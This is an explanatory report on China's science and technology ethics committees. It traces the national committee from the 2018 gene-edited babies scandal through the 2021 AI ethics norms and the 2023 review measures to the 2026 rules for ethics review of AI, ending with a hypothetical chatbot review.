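# China's science and technology ethics committees and their governance of AI

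## The origins of the national ethics committee and the 2021 AI ethics norms

China has a national system for reviewing the ethics of scientific research, and since 2026 that system has had separate rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Communist Party leaders approved the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (the "national committee") in 2019. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) oversees the system, while committees inside universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies review individual projects. MOST's trial *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review* (2023), the "2023 Measures", require an organisation in life sciences, medicine or AI to set up such a committee if its research enters ethically sensitive areas. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments added trial measures for AI in 2026. These also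 provide for outside service centres to review AI projects for organisations that lack an adequate committee.

The idea of a review committee comes from medicine. SMART (2024), a medical research academy in Shenzhen, describes a medical ethics committee as a self-governing body that judges whether research on human subjects follows ethical guidelines, to protect participants' rights. New drug trials, new surgical methods, and studies that collect patients' tissue samples or case records all need the committee's approval before they start. In the Chinese rules, ethics review means that a committee decides whether a project may go ahead, both before work starts and at intervals afterwards.

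Chinese policy applies the idea well beyond patients. The official term is *keji lunli*, "science and technology ethics". The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, defined it in *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), which Xinhua published. The "2022 Opinions" define the term as the values and rules of conduct that people must follow in scientific research and technology development, and describe such ethics as a safeguard for the healthy development of science. The 2023 Measures apply this broad definition to work with human participants, their biological samples or their personal data, and to work with laboratory animals. They also cover projects that involve neither people nor animals directly but may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Much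 AI research has no participant in the medical sense, but a committee can review it under this last category.

### The gene-edited babies

China's ethics oversight began to widen after a biomedical scandal. On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of babies whose genes he had altered with the gene-editing tool CRISPR when they were embryos. The edit disabled CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells, and the father carried the virus. Later that day 122 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in a joint statement, and hundreds more signed it over the next few days (Zhai, Lei and Qiu, 2019, *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*).

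Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen jointly investigated the case. *Making sense of it all*, a later study, quotes their findings from a Xinhua report of 21 January 2019. The scientist had secretly organised a team from June 2016 and had used forged ethics review papers to recruit eight couples between March 2017 and November 2018. Chinese rules bar people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team had other people take the blood tests. In his manuscript, the scientist claimed that the ethics committee of a Shenzhen women's and children's hospital had approved the study. The hospital denied having reviewed it and said the signatures were forged, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*.

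On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lesser sentences, according to *Human genome editing*. All three were convicted of practising medicine without a licence. Legislators added a ban on implanting edited embryos to the criminal law only after the convictions.

The experiment broke rules that existed in 2018, but enforcement was weak. Chinese guidelines let researchers culture an edited embryo for no more than 14 days and forbade implanting it. Zhai and her co-authors pointed out that the older research regulations specified no legal liability or penalties. In *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022) found that a researcher needed approval only from the local institution's committee, however grave the ethical issue, and judged that the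 review requirement existed "in name only". According to Enkai Zhang's *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* (2026), central control had also loosened in 2015, when the health authorities repealed rules that had placed gene therapy in the most strictly controlled class of medical technology, and they stopped requiring prior approval for its clinical use.

Joy Zhang and Ruipeng Lei (2023) argue in *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?* that the problems went beyond missing penalties. The state was pushing academics towards private ventures without building ethical oversight for them. Oversight was fragmented, so institutions often had little idea what the others were doing. Awareness of research ethics also varied greatly between regions and institutions. The consent form in the CRISPR baby case, for example, read like a business contract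 that protected the researchers. The scientist had filed a record of his work in a national database, but no authority reviewed it.

Accounts differ on whether the ethics committee failed in its review or never had the chance to review the project. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, write that the institutional ethics committee did not comply with the regulations, whereas the official investigators found forgery. The remedy depends on which account is right, because training and funding help a committee that reviews badly but do little about a researcher who never submits his project.

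### What the bioethicists asked for

Bioethicists Lei Ruipeng, Zhai Xiaomei, Zhu Wei and Qiu Renzong, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a commentary in *Nature* on 9 May 2019. *Chinese bioethicists call for 'reboot' of biomedical regulation* (2019) describes it as unusually frank. They called for an overhaul of the way China regulates, monitors and registers biomedical experiments, and for "severe" penalties for researchers who break the rules. Scientific American noted that they also criticised a scientific culture of *jigong jinli*, the pursuit of quick successes and short-term gains. Zou and colleagues count six proposals in all, including education, the spread of information and the prevention of discrimination.

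Zhai, Lei and Qiu went further in their essay that summer. Their central principle was *lunli xianxing*, which they translate as "ethically thinking ahead of action". It means that regulators should write tentative rules for a new and poorly understood technology after a wide ethical inquiry and before any project begins, then revise them as knowledge grows. They thought generic regulations could not cover technologies as different as gene editing and synthetic biology. They wanted scientists to publish early and negative results so others could see where a line of research was heading. They also wanted every project that used an emerging biotechnology to pass review by three committees, at the institutional, provincial or municipal, and national levels. The phrase *lunli xianxing* reappears in the 2022 Opinions as the first requirement of governance.

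The proposal for review at several levels was contested. In Zhang Zhihao's China Daily article *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* (February 2019), Zhai blamed lax oversight on review boards that were too few and not capable enough. Another expert in the article argued that a rule requiring national approval would have stopped the experiment, since approval for such work was nearly impossible to get. Zhai supported the idea but said that scientists had debated it for some time without agreeing. Such review would also have limits because, as Peng and colleagues observe, researchers may bypass review altogether by working covertly, and regulators then learn of the work too late.

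### The national committee

On 24 July 2019, eleven weeks after the *Nature* commentary, the Party's Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform approved a plan to form the national committee. Xi Jinping chaired the meeting. Xinhua's readout, *Xi Jinping Chairs the Ninth Meeting of the Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform* (2019), lists the plan first among eleven documents. Officials were to improve the rules quickly, strengthen governance mechanisms and tighten ethical supervision, according to the readout's only sentence on the subject.

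State media described the committee's tasks in similarly general terms. China Daily's *National science and technology ethics committee* (2019) reported that it would promote a more comprehensive, orderly and coordinated system of governance, with more detailed regulations. In Wang (2019), *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech*, Zhai said the committee was needed because each government department had its own standards for ethical supervision, and gaps between them let many projects escape oversight. Qiu hoped that the committee would reduce this fragmentation, find loopholes in enforcement and advise on punishments, according to a *Nature* news report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted. These tasks involve coordination and advice, and the announced ones included no power to approve or stop a particular project. The plan therefore addressed the bioethicists' complaint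 about fragmented rules but not their demand for project review at national level.

The authorities published very little about the committee. The July readout gave the plan's title but not its text, the members' names or any rules of procedure. A month later Wang reported that the details were still unreleased. There is no known public copy of the plan or official list of the founding members. The founding date is also uncertain, as Peng and colleagues put it in October 2019 and Joy Zhang and Lei put it in 2020. The secretariat is better documented. Under the 2022 Opinions, MOST does its day-to-day work, while the departments that belong to the committee handle rules, supervision and education in their own fields.

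The committee has three subcommittees, for life sciences, medicine and AI, according to Caixin's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023). *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, a study of biomedical research, warns that each subcommittee covers so much science that its workload is considerable, and proposes smaller working groups for particular technologies. The national committee also deliberated on and passed the new provisions on medical ethics review that health officials issued in February 2023, according to the National Health Commission's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Ethics Review of Life Science and Medical Research Involving Humans* (2023). Soon afterwards, a Party reorganisation changed the committee's status. Its subcommittees have also produced guidelines for specific fields.

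### A separate expert committee for AI

By the time Xi's commission met, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the "expert committee") had already issued ethical principles for AI. It is a different body from the national committee and its AI subcommittee, though it is easy to confuse with them. It grew out of industrial policy and had no connection with the gene-editing case. In 2017 the State Council published an AI development plan that called for a first set of laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025 and a fuller system by 2030. The office carrying out the plan created the expert committee, which worked under MOST and dealt only with AI.

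Its membership was public. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report from MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, counts seven members, including Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. Companies that would have to follow the principles therefore helped write them.

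On 17 June 2019 the expert committee published eight principles in *Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019): harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance. Most resemble the AI principles of other countries, but the last includes an unusual call for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future, to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits people. The document does not define "more advanced" AI or assign the research to anyone.

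### The 2021 AI norms

On 25 September 2021, the expert committee followed the principles with *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (the "2021 AI norms"). The document has 25 articles. Six basic requirements apply to everyone: to advance human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. Another 18 specific norms apply to four kinds of activity.

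| Activity | What it covers | Specific norms |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Strategy, laws and standards, allocation of resources, supervision | Govern with agility; set an example; use power properly; guard against risks; be inclusive and open |
| Research and development | Scientific research, development of technology and products | Exercise self-discipline; improve data quality; make systems safer and more transparent; avoid bias |
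| Supply | Production, operation and sale of products and services | Respect market rules; control quality; protect users' rights; prepare for emergencies |
| Use | Purchase, consumption and operation | Use AI for good; avoid misuse; do not use it illegally or maliciously; report problems; learn to use it well |

Some of these norms are concrete. Suppliers must tell users when a product contains AI, state what it can and cannot do, and give them a simple way to turn the AI off or avoid it. They must also monitor their systems for failures and plan how to compensate people for losses. The management norms bind officials, who must not use their powers over AI to infringe people's privacy, freedom or dignity. Users should report security flaws and gaps in the law.

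The fourth basic requirement covers human control. People must keep full power to make their own decisions. They have the right to refuse a service that AI provides, and to leave an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system's operation at any time, so that AI "always" stays under human control. The English translation of *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, uses "meaningful human control", a term familiar from debates about autonomous weapons, but the Chinese text has no word for "meaningful". The Chinese text also provides no test of control and does not specify who may suspend a system that serves many users at once. The closest provision is Article 17, under which suppliers must stand ready to help the relevant parties intervene in a system in accordance with the law. Developers should gradually make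 systems more controllable and explainable, and eventually verifiable and predictable.

### Legal force and early criticism

The norms apply to any person or organisation that manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. They took effect on publication under article 25. AGORA lists them as proposed and not yet enacted, which is wrong about the date but understandable, because the document is not a law or a ministry's regulation. The expert committee remained responsible for interpreting the norms and guiding their application. Article 24 allows but does not require government departments, companies and universities to write more detailed rules of their own. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note that the norms specify neither a means of enforcement nor any punishment. Any sanction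 for breaching a rule worded "must not" or "strictly forbidden" had to come from another law, such as those on personal data or competition.

Xue Lan presented the norms as useful guidance for both companies and government. In an interview on Schwarzman College's page *Xue Lan*, he argued that ignored small problems can accumulate until the whole of society opposes a technology and its development stalls. Clear norms, he said, would let companies develop AI on a healthy path. On this view, companies follow the norms because doing so is in their long-term interest.

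The MERICS researchers had already questioned that reasoning in mid-2021, a few months before the norms appeared. They saw a large gap between China's ethical principles for AI and the standards, laws and company procedures needed to apply them. Few companies had turned their pledges into concrete procedures, which took time and money. Megvii was an exception because it had an AI ethics committee, but one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined. The state was often a major customer of the same companies and bought facial recognition and ethnic profiling tools for its police. The researchers found genuine concern for ethics among Chinese scholars and companies, but thought it coexisted with the Party's use of AI for mass surveillance. The norm on the proper use of official power did not resolve that conflict, since no outside body could enforce it.

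Chinese experts also wanted firmer oversight. In *Demand Analysis and Countermeasures for AI Ethics Supervision in China*, Liu, Yang and Gao (2021) called for a framework that joined ethics to law and policy, with supervisory bodies at several levels. By 2021, Guo Rui, a scholar at Renmin University and a government adviser, was already urging companies to set up ethics committees. In *Companies May Need to Set Up Their Own Ethics Committees*, Gu, You and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, judged that China's science ethics documents since 2019, including the plan for the national committee, had offered broad guidance with few workable provisions. The 2021 AI norms mention ethics review only once, in the article on bias, under which developers should "strengthen" it while collecting data and designing algorithms. The article does not specify who should conduct the review.

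## How ethics review became a duty of institutions, 2022–2023

Since 1 January 2022, Chinese law has made institutions responsible for reviewing the ethics of their own research. Article 103 of the revised *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (China Daily's English version, 2021) requires research institutes, universities and companies to set up and use an ethics review mechanism. It also gives the national committee a statutory basis. It leaves the procedure to other state rules. The 2022 Opinions set the policy and assigned the tasks, and the 2023 Measures specified how committees must work.

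### The 2022 Opinions

Xinhua published the 2022 Opinions on 20 March 2022. The two general offices that issued them told every region and department to carry them out. MOST officials called the document China's first national guideline on the ethical governance of science and technology, according to Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022).

Researchers must follow five principles: advance human well-being, respect the right to life, uphold fairness and justice, control risks reasonably, and stay open and transparent. Respect for life includes mental health, dignity, privacy and a participant's right to know about a study and decide whether to join. Risk control includes preventing the misuse of results and avoiding danger to public and ecological security. Openness requires ways to disclose work that raises major and sensitive ethical issues. The document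 does not rank the principles or explain what a committee should do when they conflict. It also asks officials to prevent risks while promoting innovation and making China self-reliant in technology.

The national committee guides and coordinates the whole system, with the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) as its secretariat. Ministries and provincial authorities supervise institutional committees in their own fields and regions, arrange for experts to check the reviews of high-risk work, and investigate major cases. Universities, institutes, hospitals and companies have the main responsibility for ethics in their own projects. Those that do sensitive work in fields such as AI must set up a committee and give it the means to work independently.

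MOST had published a draft in July 2021, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021). The draft required a committee's approval only for work that posed high ethical risks to people or laboratory animals, whereas the final 2022 Opinions require approval for all work involving either. The final text is milder on punishment. The draft would have let authorities permanently bar a violator from relevant research, but the final text mentions only a temporary ban from government-funded projects.

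### The national committee loses rank

The 2021 draft had also called the national committee the "highest" body for advice, review, regulation and coordination in science ethics. The final text dropped this description but made the committee responsible for drawing up the list of research with high ethical risks, a task the draft had not assigned to anyone. Ministries and provincial authorities had to report to the committee regularly on their oversight work and accept supervision.

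The national committee was a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council for only a year. In March 2023 a reorganisation of Party and state bodies created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body that decides on major science strategy, policy and research projects, and made a restructured MOST its executive arm. The reorganisation plan (CSET, *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, 2023) made the national committee an "academic and professional expert committee" under the Central Commission's leadership.

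Two official notices from 2023 reflect the change. The notice of 18 February issuing the new medical research rules predates the reorganisation and cites the national committee's approval and the State Council's consent. The notice of 7 September issuing the 2023 Measures cites only the agreement of the Central Science and Technology Commission, although the national committee may well have commented on the text.

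Under Article 25 of the 2023 Measures, MOST publishes the list of high-risk research and adjusts it as needed, but the article does not specify who writes it. The national committee could still draft it, as the 2022 Opinions provide. The Measures also do not cancel the ministries' duty to report to the committee, although they create a separate channel for institutions to report to a platform that MOST runs.

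Article 40 puts MOST in charge of the overall guidance of ethics oversight. On important matters, MOST "should listen to" the national committee's professional and academic advice. The English "should" understates the duty, because the Chinese text uses the same modal verb, *ying*, for firm obligations such as setting up a committee. MOST must therefore hear the advice but need not follow it. Even this went further than the April 2023 draft, AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), whose article on supervision did not mention the committee.

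The committee's formal authority shrank, since it went from coordinating ministries to advising them. Its influence may have fallen less, because it now answers to the Party body that MOST itself serves. Its expert work also continued. According to Enkai Zhang, the subcommittees for life sciences and medicine went on to publish guidelines on human–animal chimeras, human genome editing and organoids (small tissue models grown from human cells).

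### Who must have a committee

Ten bodies issued the 2023 Measures, including MIIT, the education ministry, the health commission and the science committee of the Central Military Commission. They wanted to fix unclear responsibilities, nonstandard procedures and imperfect mechanisms, according to Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023). In Li's *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D* (2023), a MOST official described the Measures as comprehensive and generic, with uniform basic requirements for every sector.

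The 2023 Measures cover work involving people or animals, other ethically risky projects, and any work for which another law or state rule requires ethics review. The law firm Zhong Lun pointed out in *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research* that existing rules already required providers of recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis" (the use of AI to generate or alter media) to have their own arrangements for ethics review. The firm added that a working ethics committee had become a vital criterion for AI companies registering their algorithms, which gave them a commercial reason to set one up.

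Lawyers disagreed about which companies must have a committee. The duty depends on "sensitive" areas of science ethics, a term that the Measures do not define. Zhong Lun told clients that companies in fields like AI were legally obliged to set up a committee. Gu and colleagues at Han Kun thought the duty applied only to companies that worked in sensitive areas and had a substantial need for review, such as developers of drugs and medical devices, and that others could decide for themselves. They regretted that regulators had not drawn a clearer line.

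An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee cannot adequately do the review, must commission in writing a qualified committee elsewhere. So must people who do research without an employer. Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024), in a commentary in *Chinese Medical Ethics*, count the rule for individuals among the new features of the Measures.

A committee needs at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. It must include specialists in the relevant science, experts in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the institution. In ethnic autonomous areas, some members must know local conditions. The Measures set no minimum number of outsiders, so a committee could have only one or two and otherwise consist of the institution's own employees. The institution provides the committee's staff, offices and money. It must protect the committee's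 independence, but the Measures do not specify how a member should resist pressure from an employer who wants a project approved.

### From application to decision

Researchers start every project by assessing its ethical risk, using a method that their institution's committee has written. If the project falls within the scope of the 2023 Measures, its leader applies for review. The application sets out the project's purpose and plan, its likely risks, the steps to control them and an emergency plan. It also covers the team's qualifications, funding and conflicts of interest, any consent forms, and the origin of samples, data or animals.

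Committee members then judge whether the work has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable given its benefits. For AI, they check that the team handles data lawfully and that the design, implementation and application of algorithms, models and systems are fair, just, transparent, reliable and controllable. The April draft had applied such principles only to research and development. The final text extends them to application and adds the protection of users' rights. The text includes no test for any of the five qualities, so each committee must decide, for example, how much control over a system is enough.

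Under the general rules, at least five members from the different categories must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree, so four votes can be enough whatever the committee's size. The February 2023 medical rules instead require the agreement of more than half of all members. On a committee of seven, the minimum is four votes under both sets of rules, but on a committee of fifteen the medical rules require eight.

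The committee can approve a project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and a new review, or reject it. An applicant who objects may appeal in writing, but only to the committee that made the decision. After approval, the committee monitors the project and can suspend or end it. The project leader must report any change in the plan or circumstances that may alter the risks.

The 2023 Measures provide four routes:

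| Route | When it applies | Who decides | Usual time limit | Usual follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most work within scope | At least five members in a meeting, by two-thirds of those present | 30 days, with extensions | Within 12 months |
| Simplified | Minimal risk, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up where little has changed | At least two members chosen by the chair | None of its own | The committee may adjust the interval |
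| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee, with a specialist in the field present | 72 hours, including any expert re-review | Closer than normal |
| Expert re-review | Work on the re-review list | The committee, then an outside panel of at least five, by two-thirds of all its members | 30 days for the panel | Within six months |

"Minimal risk" means the risk of everyday life or of a health check-up. Two members can approve a project by the simplified route, but any negative opinion, doubt or disagreement sends it to a full meeting. No one may use an emergency as a reason to avoid review or lower its standards.

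### Expert re-review

MOST's list names seven kinds of research that need expert re-review after the institution's own committee has passed them:

1. Synthesis of new species with a major impact on human life and health, values or the environment.
2. Introduction of human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses that then develop into individuals in an animal's womb.
3. Basic research that alters the nuclear genetic material, or the laws of inheritance, of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation.
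4. Clinical research on invasive brain–computer interfaces to treat neurological and mental illness.
5. Development of human–machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
6. Development of algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness.
7. Development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

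The last three items concern AI, although the list never uses the term. Item 5 covers technology that joins a person to a machine, but only if it strongly affects the person. Item 6 covers influence over the public, which is as much a political concern as an ethical one. It sets no threshold for audience size or strength of influence, so it could cover a great many online services. Item 7 covers highly autonomous systems only where someone's safety or health is at risk. None of the three items depends on a model's size or general capability.

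According to Zhong Lun, whether work is put on the list depends on how mature, safe and controllable the technology is, how likely and severe the ethical harm would be, and whether the work is justified for its intended users. However, the institution's own committee makes the first decision about whether a particular project is on the list.

If the work is on the list, the institution asks the provincial authority or the responsible ministry to convene a panel of experts in the relevant science, ethics and law, which may not include members of the original committee. The panel checks whether the committee's opinion was lawful and whether it assessed the risks fully and reasonably. Under Article 29 of the 2023 Measures, the panel should also consider the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science in that assessment, which allows national technology goals to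 influence an ethical judgement. The panel can only agree or disagree. The institution's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, but a negative opinion amounts to a veto because it is an offence to start listed work that has not passed re-review.

Zhai, Lei and Qiu had proposed three levels of review. The 2023 Measures provide two, a first review and a re-review, but only for listed work, and the national committee conducts neither. Article 34 waives re-review if the state already requires a permit for the work and makes ethics a condition of that permit. Gu and colleagues expected this to exempt some clinical trials and research on human genetic material.

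### Registration and reports

An institution must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and each listed project within 30 days of approval. By 31 March each year, it must report on the committee's work and the progress of listed projects. Zhong Lun wrote, soon after the Measures appeared, that MOST was still developing the platform.

The platform records decisions for MOST but does not let it prevent them. Officials learn of a listed project earlier, when re-review is requested, but may never see an individual record of an ordinary project. The medical rules are stricter on this point, because researchers, committees and institutions must upload details of every approved study before it begins. Neither system would reveal a project whose leader never applied for review. To find such projects, the 2023 Measures rely on complaints, which any person or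 organisation may send to the institution or the authorities.

### Penalties that rest on other laws

Article 47 of the 2023 Measures covers institutions and researchers who obtain approval by fraud, forge review papers, start work without approval, go beyond what the committee approved or obstruct a review. Article 48 covers committee members who help with falsification, show favouritism, abuse their power or neglect their duties. Under both articles, the case goes to whichever agency has jurisdiction, which must find a punishment in other laws and rules because neither article sets one.

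Gu and colleagues point to Article 112 of the science law as one such basis. In China Daily's translation, the article has authorities order the violator to correct the breach. If the violator received public research money or made illegal gains, they also stop the work, recover the funds and confiscate the gains. In serious cases they publicise the violation, impose further administrative penalties and bar the violator for a time from state-funded research and from applying for related permits. These sanctions most affect universities and institutes that depend on public grants. A company that funds its own AI research has no grant to lose, but publicity or a ban on permits could still hurt it. The article specifies a fine for fabricating research results but none for breaches of ethics.

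Under Article 49, institutions are the first to investigate their own staff. If the institution or its head is the suspect, the authority above it investigates instead. The provincial science department handles organisations that have no higher authority, including many private companies. Provinces and ministries deal with major cases under Article 50. For government-funded projects, the body that manages the project investigates under Article 51. MOST has since revised its general rules on investigating misconduct, and the new version, in force since 20 March 2026, applies to companies as well as universities and research institutes.

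### Room for ministries and provinces

Ministries may write special rules for their own fields, and Article 54 lets those rules prevail. The April draft had allowed special rules only if their requirements were no lower than those of the Measures. The final text requires only that they conform to the "spirit" of the Measures. Gu and colleagues thought this gave ministries more freedom to adjust how strict review is but left it uncertain which rules apply.

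Provincial-level authorities can also add detail. In December 2024, Chongqing's science bureau issued operating guidelines that extend ethics review to activities in the management, development, supply and use of AI. The bureau cites as one of its sources the 2021 AI norms, which cover the same four kinds of activity. Those norms had no means of enforcement, but they now help define the scope of review in a city of some 30 million people. Separate national rules for AI followed on 3 April 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

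## The 2026 rules for ethics review of AI

The 2023 Measures let ministries write special rules for their own fields, and MIIT, which oversees the technology industry, did so for AI. The ministry already had its own science ethics committee and an expert group when it published a draft for public comment on 7 August 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates that draft, which names eleven issuing bodies. Ten bodies issued the final version, the trial *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services* (2026), or "2026 AI Measures". The culture ministry and the financial regulator dropped out, and the education ministry joined.

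The official notice of the rules is dated 20 March 2026. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* reprints the notice and reports its release on 2 April. Article 37 brought the rules into force on the day of issue, so they applied for almost two weeks before the public could read them. MIIT announced them through the state news agency on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* also gives 20 March, but Trivium China's *New AI ethics review rules include "high-risk" activity list* (2026) puts the release on 1 April and Geopolitechs puts it on 3 April.

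### What changed after the draft

The final text keeps most of the draft's 37 articles with small changes. It adds privacy to the list of principles and removes respect for intellectual property. The draft named only the science law as a basis for penalties, and the final text adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. These additions could matter to a company that has no public grant to lose, if its conduct also breaches one of those laws.

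The draft required applicants to assess the risks of a technology's intended use, misuse and abuse. The final text requires them to assess only the risks of its expected application, although it adds measures for monitoring and early warning. This change weakens the rules for advanced AI because an application can now be complete without addressing misuse, though a committee may still ask about it. MIIT's science and technology department does not discuss the change in an official explanation published on 10 April 2026.

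The final text also changed which organisations must have a committee. The draft required one of any organisation that had the means. Article 9 of the final text refers instead to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which makes the duty depend on whether the research enters ethically sensitive areas. The new text does not define "sensitive" either. Geopolitechs therefore overstates the rule in saying that all universities, institutes and companies that develop AI must have a committee. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives five as the usual minimum size of a committee, but five is only the quorum for a meeting.

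### What applicants supply and committees check

Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, called the rules an extension and refinement of the existing ethics system (Yao, 2026, *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*). That description is fair, because the 2026 AI Measures take their rules on committee charters, follow-up and re-review panels from the 2023 Measures and mostly add detail about AI.

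In the application, the project leader must describe the algorithms and how they work, the data sources and how the team obtains the data, and the testing and evaluation methods. The plan must also list the software or hardware the project will produce, the fields in which the team expects it to be used, and the intended users. This information lets a committee examine the system itself as well as the research plan.

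Article 15 then gives the committee six criteria:

| Criterion | Questions for the committee |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the work have scientific and social value? Do its aims advance human well-being and sustainable development? Are its risks reasonable given the benefits? |
| Fairness | Are the standards for choosing training data reasonable? Is the design of the algorithms, models and systems reasonable? Has the team acted to prevent bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", and to keep decisions and access to opportunities objective and inclusive? |
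| Controllability | Can the system cope with open environments, extreme conditions and interference? Can users control, guide and intervene in its basic operation? Does the team have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies? |
| Transparency | Does the team reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic, ways of interacting and potential risks? Does it use effective techniques to make the system easier to explain? |
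| Accountability | Do logs record enough about the data, algorithms, models and systems to trace every stage? Do the staff have the right qualifications? |
| Privacy | Do the team's safeguards protect private data during collection, storage, processing and use, and in the development of new data technologies? |

The draft had five criteria. Well-being came last, and privacy had no separate criterion. The draft also included a question about whether the plans for risk control and emergencies were sound and workable. Article 15 no longer contains that question, but MIIT's explanation still lists it as something reviewers should consider.

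Geopolitechs describes the six criteria as an operational system of indicators. They are more specific than the five qualities in the 2023 Measures, but none comes with a measurement or a pass mark, so two committees could read the same file and reasonably disagree about whether a model is robust enough. In November 2026, Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a similar complaint about science ethics in general. According to Science and Technology Daily, she argued that ethical claims are hard to apply because they have principles but lack concrete yardsticks. Article 4 leaves technical standards to fill this gap.

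Geopolitechs also links the new system to a mandatory human override in the algorithms that manage drivers and food couriers. No article of the 2026 AI Measures mentions such platforms or gives workers an override. The closest provisions are the questions about exploitation and user control.

A committee can require changes to a project and then review it again. Geopolitechs mistranslates this decision as "approval after modification". A company that relied on this translation, made the changes and started work would be acting without approval. However, the Chinese list of possible decisions is open-ended, so a committee can probably still grant the conditional approval that the 2023 Measures allow.

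The rules add deadlines for appeals. An applicant has three working days after receiving a decision to object, and if the grounds are good, the committee must decide again within seven working days. Three days is a short time to answer a technical objection from the committee, and the appeal still goes to the same committee. In a public emergency, the first review of a listed project should take no more than 36 hours, which leaves time for the expert re-review within the overall 72-hour limit.

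### Service centres and small firms

Under the 2026 AI Measures, an organisation without an adequate ethics committee must have its AI projects reviewed by a service centre, not by another organisation's committee. A developer with no employer must also use a service centre. A province or ministry may set up a centre within an existing organisation. Centres review projects on commission, train staff and give advice. They must employ full-time specialists, accept official supervision and file an annual report on the national platform.

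A centre may also carry out expert re-reviews. The draft already let authorities delegate that work, but it did not explicitly bar a centre from re-reviewing a project it had passed itself. Article 11 of the final text forbids this, but it does not prevent two centres from regularly checking each other's decisions.

The rules on how centres decide are looser than those for committees. A committee must include specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. A centre "may refer to" the committee rules when it organises a review, so it has no firm obligation to include the same range of specialists or follow the same voting procedure. How it conducts reviews will depend largely on the province or ministry that supervises it.

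Small firms are the centres' obvious customers. Article 5 promises them more support with ethics review, and in its explanation of the rules, MIIT presents the wider supply of testing, certification and advice as a way to lower their compliance costs. Other articles encourage shared datasets for ethics review and general tools for risk management and auditing. None of these articles provides funding or limits what a centre may charge.

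### MIIT's lead and the re-review list

MOST still guides science ethics as a whole, but Article 29 puts MIIT in charge of AI ethics, together with other departments. MIIT also leads in interpreting the rules. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, MIIT helped guide the release of an international action plan on AI ethics, according to Xinhua. The plan calls on countries to classify and grade risks.

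MIIT and MOST now draw up the AI re-review list with other departments, whereas MOST published the general list under the 2023 Measures. The new list has only three items: human–machine fusion systems, systems that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for risky settings. These nearly repeat the last three of the seven items on the 2023 list, so the new list adds no new kind of work despite two and a half years of rapid progress in AI. The draft had the same three items.

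Trivium China calls the listed activities "high-risk", a term the list does not use. SESEC, which compares the list with the European Union's AI Act, is more precise. It concludes that the list triggers an extra procedure but is not a formal risk classification. A listed project does not have to meet a higher technical standard.

### A chatbot model from application to follow-up

Suppose a private company wants to develop a chatbot model for the general public. Millions of people may ask it about news and politics, so it could sway public opinion.

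The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee before work starts. The application describes the model's design, the sources of its training text, the planned tests, the expected users, and the risks, with plans to monitor and control those risks. The risks are too great for the simplified route, so the project should go to a full meeting. Members might ask how the team selected the training text, whether the model answers some groups of users worse than others, how it behaves when users try to mislead it, and what happens to the private details users enter.

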